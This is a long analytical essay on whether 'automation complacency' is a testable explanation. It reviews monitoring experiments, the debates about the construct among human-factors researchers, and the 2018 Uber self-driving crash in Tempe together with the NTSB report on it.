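On the night of December 29, 1972, an Eastern Airlines jet circled near Miami on autopilot while its crew tried to find out why a landing-gear light hadn't come on. The autopilot stopped holding altitude, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades before anyone realised what was happening. Wickens attributes the crash to over-reliance on the autopilot, but it isn't obvious what evidence would prove this wrong.

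Popper had a similar worry about the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men as needing to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting the rescue. An investigator who hasn't defined complacency can likewise use it to explain very different behaviour. The investigator can say the crew were complacent about the flight if they were chatting about their holidays, or complacent about the altitude if they were absorbed in the landing-gear light. If they looked at the altimeter and misread it, the investigator can say that complacency led them to see what they expected.

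An investigator can make a verdict of complacency refutable by specifying what it implies. For example, "Nobody checked the altitude in the last two minutes, when the crew should have checked it every thirty seconds" could be refuted if the cockpit voice recorder picked up someone reading out the altitude. Someone could also dispute whether the crew needed to check that often. The recorder can't detect self-satisfaction, so a verdict about the crew's feelings is much harder to contradict, which is a reason to give it less weight.

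A missed failure is evidence of complacency, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose that one pilot in ten checks the altimeter too seldom. These pilots miss a certain failure 30 percent of the time, and the other pilots miss it 10 percent of the time because the warning light is dim. If 1,000 pilots face the failure, 30 of the 100 who check too seldom will miss it, and so will 90 of the 900 who check often enough. An investigator who called all 120 complacent would be wrong about 90 of them, or 75 percent.

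The same inference could be sound if the light were brighter. If pilots who check often enough missed the failure only 1 percent of the time, they would make up 9 of the 39 who missed it, and the investigator would be right about 77 percent of the time. To judge the pilot, therefore, the investigator needs to know how often careful pilots miss the same signal. That rate can be measured in a simulator but rarely from a single accident.

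Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies to any report that infers complacency from the missed failure alone, but it would not apply to one that compared a record of the crew's checking with a stated standard. Adding lost situation awareness as a second label doesn't help if the investigator infers each label from the other, the circularity Flach warned about.

### De Winter's compromise

In 2014, Joost de Winter tried to settle the dispute by comparing it with an older one about whether psychologists can measure sensations. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered that question between 1932 and 1940, and its main target became a loudness scale devised by the American psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. The physicist Norman Campbell objected that measurement requires some way of adding. Two one-kilogram stones balance a two-kilogram stone, but nobody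 had explained what it would mean to add one sensation to another. Stevens responded by broadening the definition of measurement to include assigning numbers to things by any consistent rule.

De Winter also drew on the statistician David Hand, who places measurements on a continuum. At the representational end, numbers reflect real relations among the things measured, as weights do. At the operational end, the measuring procedure defines the quantity, and people judge the procedure by how well it predicts. A quality-of-life questionnaire, for example, might help predict suicide risk even if no single quantity underlies the answers. De Winter placed workload and situation awareness near the operational end and concluded that it was irrelevant whether they reflect an empirical reality. This conclusion largely agrees with the position of Parasuraman and colleagues.

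If we treat complacency the same way, it means no more than, say, a high score on the questionnaire about cash machines and other automated devices. "High scorers will miss more failures in next month's simulation" is then a falsifiable and possibly useful prediction. But "he missed the failure because he was complacent" becomes "he missed it because he would have scored highly", which isn't much of an explanation.

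The compromise has another drawback. If each procedure defines its own construct, a questionnaire and a count of glances can't give conflicting results about how complacent somebody is, because they measure different things by definition. The awkward results about workload would then be no problem, and researchers would lose one of the few tests that a construct can fail. Matthews and colleagues offer the operational approach as one way to deal with those results, but they acknowledge that it gives up theory in favour of practical use.

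De Winter himself worried that an operational science might not correct its mistakes. He found about 30 questionnaires for measuring workload and, for 22 of them, counted the documents on Google Scholar that mentioned each one in successive four-year periods. Use of the NASA Task Load Index had grown rapidly, while use of many others was short-lived. Researchers had known about some of the index's faults since the 1980s, including inconsistent labels on its rating scales, but hadn't fixed them, and rivals that did as well or better in comparisons hadn't become popular. De Winter concluded that people used the index mostly because other people did.

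Counting mentions can't establish why people chose a questionnaire, and some may have chosen the most common one to compare their results with earlier studies. But his finding is a problem for the 2008 reply, because if constructs are justified by what they predict, someone has to discard the measures that predict poorly.

Stevens eventually found that people's judgements of a stimulus follow the formula *J* = *kI*ᵃ, where *J* is the judgement, *I* is the physical intensity and the exponent *a* has a characteristic value for each type of sensation. An experimenter who doubles the intensity of a light can calculate how much brighter people should judge it to be, and their actual judgements can show that the formula is wrong. De Winter knew of nothing as powerful in human factors. He hoped that researchers would either collect enough quantitative evidence to make such predictions or connect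 their constructs more firmly to something observable, such as brain activity.

### Dekker's objection

Dekker replied in 2015 that calling these constructs operational was "an ethical cop-out". He argued that investigators treat them as real causes, whatever researchers intend. He noted that 85 percent of Australian air safety investigators' reports in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. American investigators had combined it with complacency to explain why a crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, in an accident that killed 49 people. Prosecutors had begun to use the same vocabulary against operators. Charles Billings, who had co-written NASA's first report on its incident reporting system in 1976, had made a related objection in the 1990s, when he told a conference on situation awareness that "constructs cannot cause anything!"

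Dekker's argument doesn't show that de Winter was wrong about measurement. A questionnaire score may predict missed failures even if courts misuse the word "complacency". But the 2008 reply that Dekker was attacking supports his objection. If a construct isn't a statement of fact, as on the 2008 reply's account, an investigator can't list it among the facts that caused a crash. Anyone who accepts that account should therefore object as strongly as Dekker does to reports that list complacency as a cause.

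The researchers who answered Dekker in the same issue of the journal wrote mainly about situation awareness. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) summarised their positions in *Situation awareness*, the editorial that introduced the exchange. Mica Endsley, a leading theorist of situation awareness, argued that the construct was valid and useful and that using it didn't imply blaming the operator. Patrick Millot acknowledged its imperfections but preferred to improve it. Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton accepted much of Dekker's criticism of the construct's focus on individuals and proposed studying awareness across a whole system, including its equipment.

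### The exchange of 2024 and 2025

De Winter later took a much harsher view of his field. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, listed complacency among the field's characteristic terms, along with human error, workload and situation awareness. They mainly criticized the last two, which they considered internally inconsistent and poor predictors. They accepted asking people how demanding a task was, but objected to treating the answers as evidence of a coherent psychological entity.

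De Winter and Eisma borrowed a diagnosis from Meehl, who observed in 1978 that weak theories in psychology tend to fade away as scientists lose interest, without being refuted. A theory that fades this way may still be falsifiable, because it might well have failed a test if someone had run one. They recommended describing measurements in detail and adopting an operationalist philosophy, so that people stop treating constructs as causes. De Winter still accepted operationalism, but he now wanted to use it to prevent the misuse that Dekker had said it excused.

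They also challenged the prediction that people supervising automation will inevitably become complacent, which they said researchers had made for decades. A 2019 study had found that people driving with Tesla's Autopilot remained "functionally vigilant", meaning they responded effectively to challenging situations. In reply, Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, pointed to safety recalls and fatal Tesla crashes, and to the lack of data comparing accident rates with and without Autopilot in similar conditions.

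Both sides accept that evidence can count against a claim of complacency, but neither has enough to settle it. Some fatal crashes would occur even if most drivers stayed watchful, and drivers who were watchful during one study may check less after several more years without a failure. Calling complacency inevitable doesn't help either, since a single driver who stayed vigilant would refute that. A prediction of how much drivers' checking declines, and after how long, would be more useful to a car designer and much harder to defend if it were wrong.

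Endsley and Sasangohar also claimed that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique. As evidence that the field's constructs work, they cited Endsley's review of 243 studies, in which situation awareness predicted performance in 89 percent of the studies that used objective measures, with an average correlation of 0.46. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, preferred another review, which had found a correlation of 0.26. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that situation awareness statistically accounts for, about 21 percent for the first and 7 percent for the second.

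De Winter and Eisma argued that even a respectable correlation with performance does not show that a construct is valid, because almost any self-rating correlates with performance at 0.2 to 0.5. They asked for evidence that low situation awareness differs from being distracted, being forgetful or believing that one could have done better. Objective tests are less open to this objection than self-ratings. The same demand applies to complacency, which could fail to meet it. If how distracted, bored or tired people were predicted the automation failures they missed as well as a complacency score did, the score would add nothing.

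The 2008 reply answers the charge that research using these constructs can't be tested, but "debunked" is too strong a word for what it achieved. The correlations that Endsley and Sasangohar cite concern situation awareness, not complacency. A correlation across hundreds of people also can't establish whether one crew was complacent on one night, and the critics' case is strongest against such verdicts.

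Hollnagel and Dekker's paper of December 2024 argues that human variability is an indispensable asset, because people constantly adjust their work to make up for flaws in design. The paper does not return to falsification, but Popper's test should apply to this claim too. If people's adjustments explain both why work usually goes well and why it sometimes goes badly, the claim fits any outcome. One of the paper's examples is specific enough to test. Anaesthetists and technicians had to relabel and rearrange a new monitoring system before each heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes in the patient's blood pressure. One could predict from this that teams in a simulator would notice such changes later if they had to use the display as delivered, and the experiment might show that they don't.

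## Do the laboratory experiments explain missed failures or only measure them?

The experiments show that people catch fewer automation failures under certain conditions, but reveal much less about why. Most experimenters measured complacency by counting missed failures or timing late responses.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh adopted this definition explicitly in a study of 120 non-pilots, describing automation-induced complacency as "inability to detect an automation malfunction". On that definition, "she missed the malfunction because she was complacent" means that she missed it because she was unable to detect it. The researchers asked whether training, automation reliability and workload affect how many malfunctions people miss, and that question doesn't depend on the definition.

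### The central experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in more detail what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

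The participants worked on three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for a pointer that had shifted from its normal position. A computer usually did the third task for them. When it detected a shift, a red light came on and it corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

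Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half of the people in the constant-reliability group, the computer detected 14 of the 16 in every block, or 87.5 percent. For the other half it detected 9, or about 56 percent (some later accounts give 52). In the variable-reliability group, the computer alternated between these two levels from block to block. Its average reliability was therefore the same for both groups, and they differed only in whether that reliability stayed constant.

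People in the constant group caught about 33 percent of the faults the computer missed, compared with about 82 percent in the variable group. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught about 97 percent, whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

The experimenters ruled out several ordinary explanations for these findings. Both groups had been equally good at spotting faults when they did all three tasks by hand. The two groups also responded equally fast to the faults they caught, so the variable group wasn't trading speed for accuracy. The gap between them was small enough to be due to chance in the first ten-minute block, but not in any of the eleven that followed. The constant group didn't improve over nearly two hours, which agrees with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice does not overcome the effect.

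More surprisingly, the constant group did about as badly when the computer missed seven faults in each block as when it missed two. If people looked at the gauges as often as was worthwhile, those with seven faults to find should have looked more and caught a larger share. This comparison is weak, since each half of the group probably contained only six people. But the design of the task may also have kept inattentive participants from learning how often the computer failed. An unnoticed fault disappeared after ten seconds, and only someone who pressed the right key saw the pointer jump back to the centre. A participant who rarely looked would have seen few faults and could reasonably have concluded that there were few.

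The experimenters told both groups to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Participants who gave the gauges little attention were therefore partly following instructions. This can't explain the gap between the groups, since both received the same instructions, but it does make it harder to call a detection rate of 33 percent negligent. Whether it was negligent depends on how often participants should have looked at the gauges, a question Bagheri and Jamieson later addressed with a model of sampling.

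### A mindset that nobody measured

Parasuraman and colleagues did propose a cause, which they borrowed from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She used the term "premature cognitive commitment" for a mindset that people form when they first encounter a device and that strengthens when they keep encountering it in the same way. Someone who works with a computer that never changes should settle on an opinion of it early and stop questioning it, while someone whose computer keeps changing should stay open-minded. The experimenters therefore predicted that the two groups would start out similar and then diverge, which is roughly what happened.

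The theory did better than a guess about the direction of the difference, because it also predicted how the difference would develop over time. But the experimenters inferred the mindset from the missed faults and did not measure it separately, and other causes would produce the same drift. For example, the variable group may have become better at the task. After an hour of catching four faults in five, they had practised recognising a shifted pointer far more than people who caught one in three.

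The results from the last 20 minutes fit both explanations. The experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection, so participants had to find all 16 faults in each block themselves. The constant group improved but never reached the level of the variable group, which either a hardened opinion of the computer or a lack of practice would explain. To separate the two, an experimenter could give the constant group extra practice on the gauges before switching the automation off. If practice closed the gap, premature commitment would explain little of the difference between the groups.

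It's also unclear where the constant group's attention went. The people in it neglected the gauges but did no better with the joystick or the fuel. They should have done better if people neglect an automated task because they are busy with the manual ones, as most later writers assume. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the variable group's better detection of faults did not come from taking attention away from the other tasks. Perhaps a glance at a gauge takes so little time that its effect on the other tasks doesn't show in an error averaged over ten minutes, or perhaps people in the constant group had attention to spare and didn't use it. The second possibility is closer to what people ordinarily mean by complacency, but the scores are consistent with both.

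### Two hours at a simulated radar screen

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice conflicts, in which two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced conflicts, but it missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

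Thackray and Touchstone expected students with the aid to rely on it and miss more of these two conflicts than students who had never had an aid, especially the later conflict. The students with the aid caught 35 of 40, and the others caught 36 of 40. With so few conflicts, a real difference of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed, but a difference as large as the 49 points between the groups in the 1993 experiment would have been very hard to miss.

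However, students with the aid took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the first conflict it missed, twice as long as the 14.1 seconds the others needed. For the last conflict, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Many researchers count slow detection as complacency, and by that definition the aid did make students complacent, at least until it had failed once, but it didn't if complacency is measured by the number of conflicts missed. An experimenter who chooses between these measures after the experiment can therefore report either conclusion.

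Thackray and Touchstone also measured how people scanned the screen in a way that didn't depend on the aid's failures. Occasionally, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and the students had to report it. Nobody missed any of these, and students with the aid found them about as quickly as those without it throughout the session. This suggests that they kept looking at the screen. But the Xs were obvious at a glance, while noticing a conflict required comparing the altitudes of several aircraft. The students with the aid may have stopped making those comparisons even though they were still looking at the screen.

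Thackray and Touchstone suggested that students caught the aid's failures because they knew they were there to catch them. The experimenters had told them that an important part of the job was to back up the computer, and students tended to take the simulation seriously. Two hours may also have been too short for anyone to become complacent. A different possible reason is that the students had no separate manual task competing for their attention. Later research found that people watch gauges well when they have nothing else to do.

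The 1993 experiment tested the effect of competing tasks by removing them, but it didn't test the effect of the instructions. One set of experimenters told people to back up the computer, and the other told them to concentrate on something else. The two experiments also differed in the display, the number of failures and the time allowed for noticing one, so their results alone don't show how much the instructions contributed. Repeating the gauge experiment and telling half the participants that their main job was to back up the computer would show this, which would be useful to people who write cockpit procedures.

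### A single failure

Automation in real aircraft doesn't fail several times in ten minutes, so in 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman made the test more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a session. People who also had manual tasks to do often missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the automation failing often.

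But the decline over the session could also be explained by the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people to get worse at noticing rare signals over time even when no machine is helping them. Researchers have studied it since the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps and found that they missed more of them after half an hour. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, the students who had no computer aid to rely on also slowed down. They took an average of 19.8 seconds to notice that two aircraft were at the same altitude during the first hour, and 30.4 seconds during the second.

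To show that automation makes people miss more failures, an experimenter has to compare people who monitor with automation to people who do the same monitoring for the same time without it. The comparison shows how much of the decline in detection is due to having a machine do the work. A pilot who misses a failure three hours into a flight may have been affected by the automation, the three hours, or both, and calling him complacent doesn't show which.

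### Where the controllers looked

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers, rather than students, an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it, so their experience evidently didn't protect them.

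Records of the controllers' eye movements provide a measure separate from the missed faults. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked less at the part of the display where they could have seen it than controllers who caught it. Saying that a controller missed the conflict because he hardly looked is a short explanation but a real one, because he could have looked often and still missed it, or hardly looked and caught it by luck.

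The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it sorts the controllers by whether they caught the conflict. Someone who suspects that two aircraft are converging will keep looking back at them, so noticing the conflict may have caused some of the extra looking, rather than the other way around. Looks made before the conflict began would be better evidence. Second, the records don't show why some controllers looked less. They may have trusted the aid, been busy with other aircraft, or scanned the display in a habitual order that left that part until last. A controller who looked less than a colleague also didn't necessarily look too little, since the colleague may have been neglecting something else.

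### Looking at the gauge and missing it

In 1997, Duley and colleagues put the automated gauges where participants were already looking to do a manual task. Participants still missed failures, which suggests that looking in the wrong place isn't the only cause.

This is probably the most awkward of these results for anyone who defines complacency as looking too rarely. Moving a gauge into someone's line of sight makes the time between looks very short, so anyone who still misses failures must have a low chance of recognising one at each look. People can fail to notice even striking things in plain view when they are concentrating on something else. In an experiment Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999, about half of the people counting passes in a basketball game didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walking among the players.

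One could save the definition by saying that sampling a gauge means attending to it, not just looking at it. That may well be right, but an eye tracker can't record attention, and if the experimenter infers inattention from the missed failure, the explanation is circular again. The experimenter needs some other sign of attention and could, for example, stop the simulation at an unexpected moment and ask the participant where each pointer was. People who had attended to the gauges should be able to answer even if no fault had occurred.

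The results with the controllers and with the relocated gauges come from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that at least two processes can lead to a missed failure. Both results fit the account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which attention has a central role.

### Does trust explain the difference?

Trust is the inner cause researchers propose most often. Bailey and Scerbo found some support for it in 2007, when people who said they trusted a simulated system more were also worse at monitoring it. But the measured link between trust and monitoring is weak overall, and few researchers have shown that trust causes the difference in monitoring.

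Even a strong correlation between trust and missed failures would be hard to interpret. A reliable machine gives people a reason to trust it and also leaves them with fewer failures to find, so trust could accompany poor monitoring without causing it. An experimenter could separate trust from reliability by giving everyone the same machine and telling half of them that its manufacturer had a poor record. If the warning lowered their trust but not the number of failures they missed, trust would not explain the misses.

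### Scores on a questionnaire

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman hoped their questionnaire, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, would identify people who are prone to complacency. In 1993 they compared people's scores with the number of automation failures each person caught. The two were correlated only among people who scored high on the questionnaire. Within that group the correlation was −0.42, so people with higher scores tended to catch fewer failures.

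A correlation of that size accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in the failures caught, which would be respectable if it held for everyone. Finding it only in the high-scoring group is suspicious, because people in that group differ less from one another than people in the whole sample do, which normally weakens a correlation. Perhaps the attitudes matter only above some threshold, or perhaps the correlation was a fluke, which is more likely when researchers look at several groups and find a result in one. Researchers would need a new sample to find out, and preferably they would state the threshold beforehand.

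In 2019, researchers revised the questionnaire and gave both versions to 475 people online. They also asked how often each person would monitor machines such as a self-driving car when very busy. Scores on the original were almost unrelated to these answers, with a correlation of −0.08. The original's statements also did not fall into the four groups that its inventors had found among 139 people.

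The new version has ten statements, which turned out to measure two nearly separate attitudes. The statements about using automation to lighten one's workload did no better than the original version, with a correlation of −0.07. The others are about whether watching automation is worth the trouble. People who thought it wasn't said they would monitor less, with a correlation of −0.38. That is an improvement, but nobody in the study had to monitor anything, and these people were giving almost the same answer twice. Someone who agrees that constant monitoring is a waste of time can hardly then say that he would monitor constantly.

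The revision helps to explain why scores and behaviour didn't match in the 2024 experiment with traffic-route recommendations, where the lower scores were on the statements about workload. If those statements measure how willing people are to hand work to a machine, and not how carefully they watch it afterwards, the scores don't contradict the behaviour.

### Checking the work of an AI system

Writers are beginning to apply the word "complacency" to reviewing written work as well as monitoring gauges. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a trade article on AI tools in the workplace, describes someone who accepts a security fix because the AI system has been right 99 percent of the time, and doesn't notice that the fix will slow the program down. The article treats trust as an attitude and complacency as the behaviour of checking less because one believes the system doesn't need checking.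 It adds that "people can be fully attentive and still complacent."

This definition is better than most because it doesn't mention the outcome. A company could record whether programmers run a speed test before they accept a fix from the AI system, including on the many days when the fix is good. It could then compare that with how often they test fixes from colleagues. If they test half of their colleagues' fixes and a tenth of the AI system's, they are checking the AI system less, whether or not a bad fix ever gets through. If they rarely run speed tests on anyone's work, the AI system hasn't changed their behaviour.

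A log of the tests can show that a programmer checked less, but not that he did so because he thought checking unnecessary. He may have had a deadline, or the test may take an hour to run. UXmatters calls trust a prerequisite of complacency, so by that definition a programmer who distrusts the system but accepts its fix for lack of time isn't complacent. His log entry could be identical to a complacent programmer's. To tell them apart, one would have to ask them, or shorten the test to a minute and see who starts running it.

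### What the word adds

Suppose a psychologist has to predict whether a pilot will notice that a computer has stopped watching an engine gauge. It would help her to know that the computer has behaved the same way for months, that the pilot is busy with two other tasks, and that he has been at work for three hours. The experiments give her some reason to expect a late response from anyone in that position. Being told that the pilot is also complacent would improve her prediction only if someone had measured his complacency in advance and the measure distinguished him from equally busy pilots with the same computer. Complacency questionnaires haven't yet done this reliably.

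The word "complacency" may still be useful as a heading for this research. Using it as a cause adds the claim that missed failures have a common source in the operator's attitude, and the experiments give that claim little support. Some of the controllers hardly looked in the right place, while other people missed the faults even with the gauges in front of them. A designer who called both groups complacent might move the display for both, which would probably not help the second group.

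## How does the word turn a missed signal into a fault of character?

Someone who calls a pilot "complacent" usually means both that he checked too little and that he ought to have cared more. Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for words like this, which describe and evaluate at once; "cruel" and "brave" are other examples. Moray and Inagaki objected to "complacent" partly because it implies that the operator is at fault. The blame may be deserved, but a reader can easily accept it along with the description, without asking what evidence supports it.

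### From a late response to a careless person

Suppose a ship's engineer supervises an automatic cooling system at night. A pump fails at 2:05, the temperature on his display starts to climb, and he notices at 2:20, too late to save the engine. "He checked the temperature every 20 minutes" is a claim about his behaviour that an investigator could disprove with a log. To get from there to "he was complacent", the investigator has to reason roughly that the engineer missed a visible signal, that a careful engineer would have seen it, and that this engineer therefore didn't care enough.

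A late response doesn't show that he missed anything. He may have seen the reading at once and blamed it on a faulty sensor, much as the pilots of the VIP jet dismissed their warning light. To find out, the investigator would have to ask him or find evidence of what he did when the temperature began to rise.

To show that the engineer could have noticed the signal, the investigator needs to know whether he could read the display from where he was working, and whether the first few degrees looked different from an ordinary fluctuation. An investigator who already knows which of forty readings mattered can easily overestimate how noticeable the signal was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing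 it had influenced them.

The claim about a careful engineer requires a comparison, either with what other engineers do or with what the ship's procedures require. Without one, people tend to judge by the outcome. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski demonstrated this in 1995 by asking people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. More than half of those who considered parallel evidence after a flood found the city negligent for not paying for the precaution.

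Even if careful engineers check every ten minutes and the man on watch checked every 20, we know only that he fell short, not why. Somebody may have taught him to check that often, or he may have been alone and repairing a leak. An engineer who cares a great deal about safety might spend most of the night beside the wrong machine because he thinks it is the most likely to fail.

A neutral description can include all of this: "He checked every 20 minutes, the company's instructions required every ten, and he was repairing a leak at the time." The reader can then see what the grounds for criticism are. A plain description can also mislead, if the investigator writes "only every 20 minutes" or leaves out the leak.

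### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

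A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's inattention, so the Board didn't have to infer it from the collision. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down once more about six seconds before the impact, raised her eyes about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show the whole time.

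The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it stopped using the record of where she had been. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second at that point and relied on the driver to act instead. The system didn't alert the driver when the delay began, and an alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken the wheel three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

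The Board seriously considered whether a driver could have seen Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, police officers repeated the scene under the same lighting, and the officer driving reported seeing a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet away. He was travelling at 5 mph and taking part in a visibility test, so this doesn't show what an ordinary driver would have noticed at 44 mph. The Board relied more on the shape of the road. It accepted that even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before the impact. It calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

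That estimate seems cautious. The Board apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left until the impact. But a braking car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds than one that keeps its speed. The car was 243 feet away when it left the curve and could have stopped in a little over 70 feet, which would have given the driver about 2.6 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash, or at least hit her at a lower speed.

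The evidence is much weaker on why Vasquez wasn't looking. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let drivers note unusual events, but its records showed no interaction at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said the television show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The Board had concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, though that phone was out of the camera's view.

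If the lawyers were right that she was reading messages from work, her eyes were still off the road for the same five seconds, and Herzberg was in the same danger. But most people would judge her less harshly for that than for watching *The Voice*. The recording of her gaze is excellent evidence of how she monitored the road, but it can't settle which of the two she was doing.

### Who answered for it

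Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In her letter returning it, the Yavapai County attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She left open whether to charge Vasquez and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", because she thought the video probably didn't show the collision accurately.

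A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on August 27, 2020, and she pleaded not guilty on September 15 (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*). The Maricopa County attorney, Allister Adel, called distracted driving "an issue of great importance" (Engadget, *Uber backup driver charged with negligent homicide in self-driving accident*). In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, asked the court to send the case back, arguing that the state hadn't presented its evidence fairly to the grand jury.

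In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Morrison told the court that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied, according to NHPR, that "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

That wasn't quite true. Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, partly so that it could run more cars. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the driver and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her of her duties. But the tablet had required no input from Vasquez for the last 19 minutes of the trip, so the extra task can't explain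 why she was looking down.

### What the Board blamed on complacency

Neither Brady's remark nor Adel's depended on the word "complacency". People can also condemn an operator by talking about distraction, so removing the word from accident reports wouldn't have protected Vasquez. The Board did write about automation complacency, and it applied the term to the company as well as to her.

The Board concluded that Vasquez's long visual distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". This explains little, because the Board had defined automation complacency as a drop in performance that results from inadequate monitoring. Looking at a phone is inadequate monitoring, so by that definition her distraction caused the complacency rather than resulting from it. The Board also quoted the ASRS definition in a footnote, but it had no evidence that she was self-satisfied. She had started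 the television show about three minutes before the car reached a public road, which looks more like a decision than a gradual loss of vigilance, although she may have learned on earlier trips that she could get away with it.

Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, was less careful in a statement he added to the report. He asked why anyone would look at a phone so often, noted that Vasquez had completed the same trip 73 times, and answered, "Automation complacency!" He gave the same answer for why Uber had taken the second person out of its cars. The 73 uneventful trips are the real explanation for Vasquez's phone use. Uber's managers had made a staffing decision, which is different from monitoring a machine.

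The Board's main conclusion about Uber is harder for the critics to dismiss. The Board found that the company hadn't adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency or developed effective countermeasures, and that this contributed to the crash. This finding makes complacency a foreseeable hazard of the job, like dust in a quarry, which the employer has to address. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at a recording of Vasquez, who received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

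The Board's recommendations are also evidence against the idea that the term directs attention to individuals. It addressed all six to the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber, not to drivers. But the recommendations refer to "operator inattentiveness" and to monitoring the operator's "engagement", and don't mention complacency. The Board could have made the same case against Uber using those words instead.

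In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes about human factors in accidents, objects that the Board named Vasquez as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributing factor, even though it recognised that routine trips wear down a driver's vigilance. He calls automation complacency a folk-psychology concept that locates the fault in a person's head. Yet elsewhere on his website, Visual Expert, he writes that the conditions that create great automation complacency are well known. He seems to find the term useful for discussing conditions but to object to using it to assign blame.

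The Board's reasoning is in tension with its own statement that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If almost anyone would have stopped watching the road after 73 uneventful trips, Vasquez's failure to watch it is little evidence of a fault particular to her. But people can be poor monitors without watching television at the wheel, and most of the research the Board cited is about people who missed failures while trying to do the task.

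Uber could have found out how unusual she was by checking a random sample of 100 trips. The 18 drivers it caught don't give a rate, because it checked recordings infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation. If drivers had been looking at phones on two of the sampled trips, it would be reasonable to ask what was different about those drivers, but 60 such trips would have to be explained by something about the job.

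### A standard stated in advance

None of this makes it unfair to blame Vasquez. Uber banned its drivers from using phones, went over the rule in their first week of training, and could fire them for breaking it. Arizona law also prohibits watching a screen while driving. She didn't have to work out for herself how often a careful person would look at the road, whereas the ship's engineer might have to decide how often to read a temperature.

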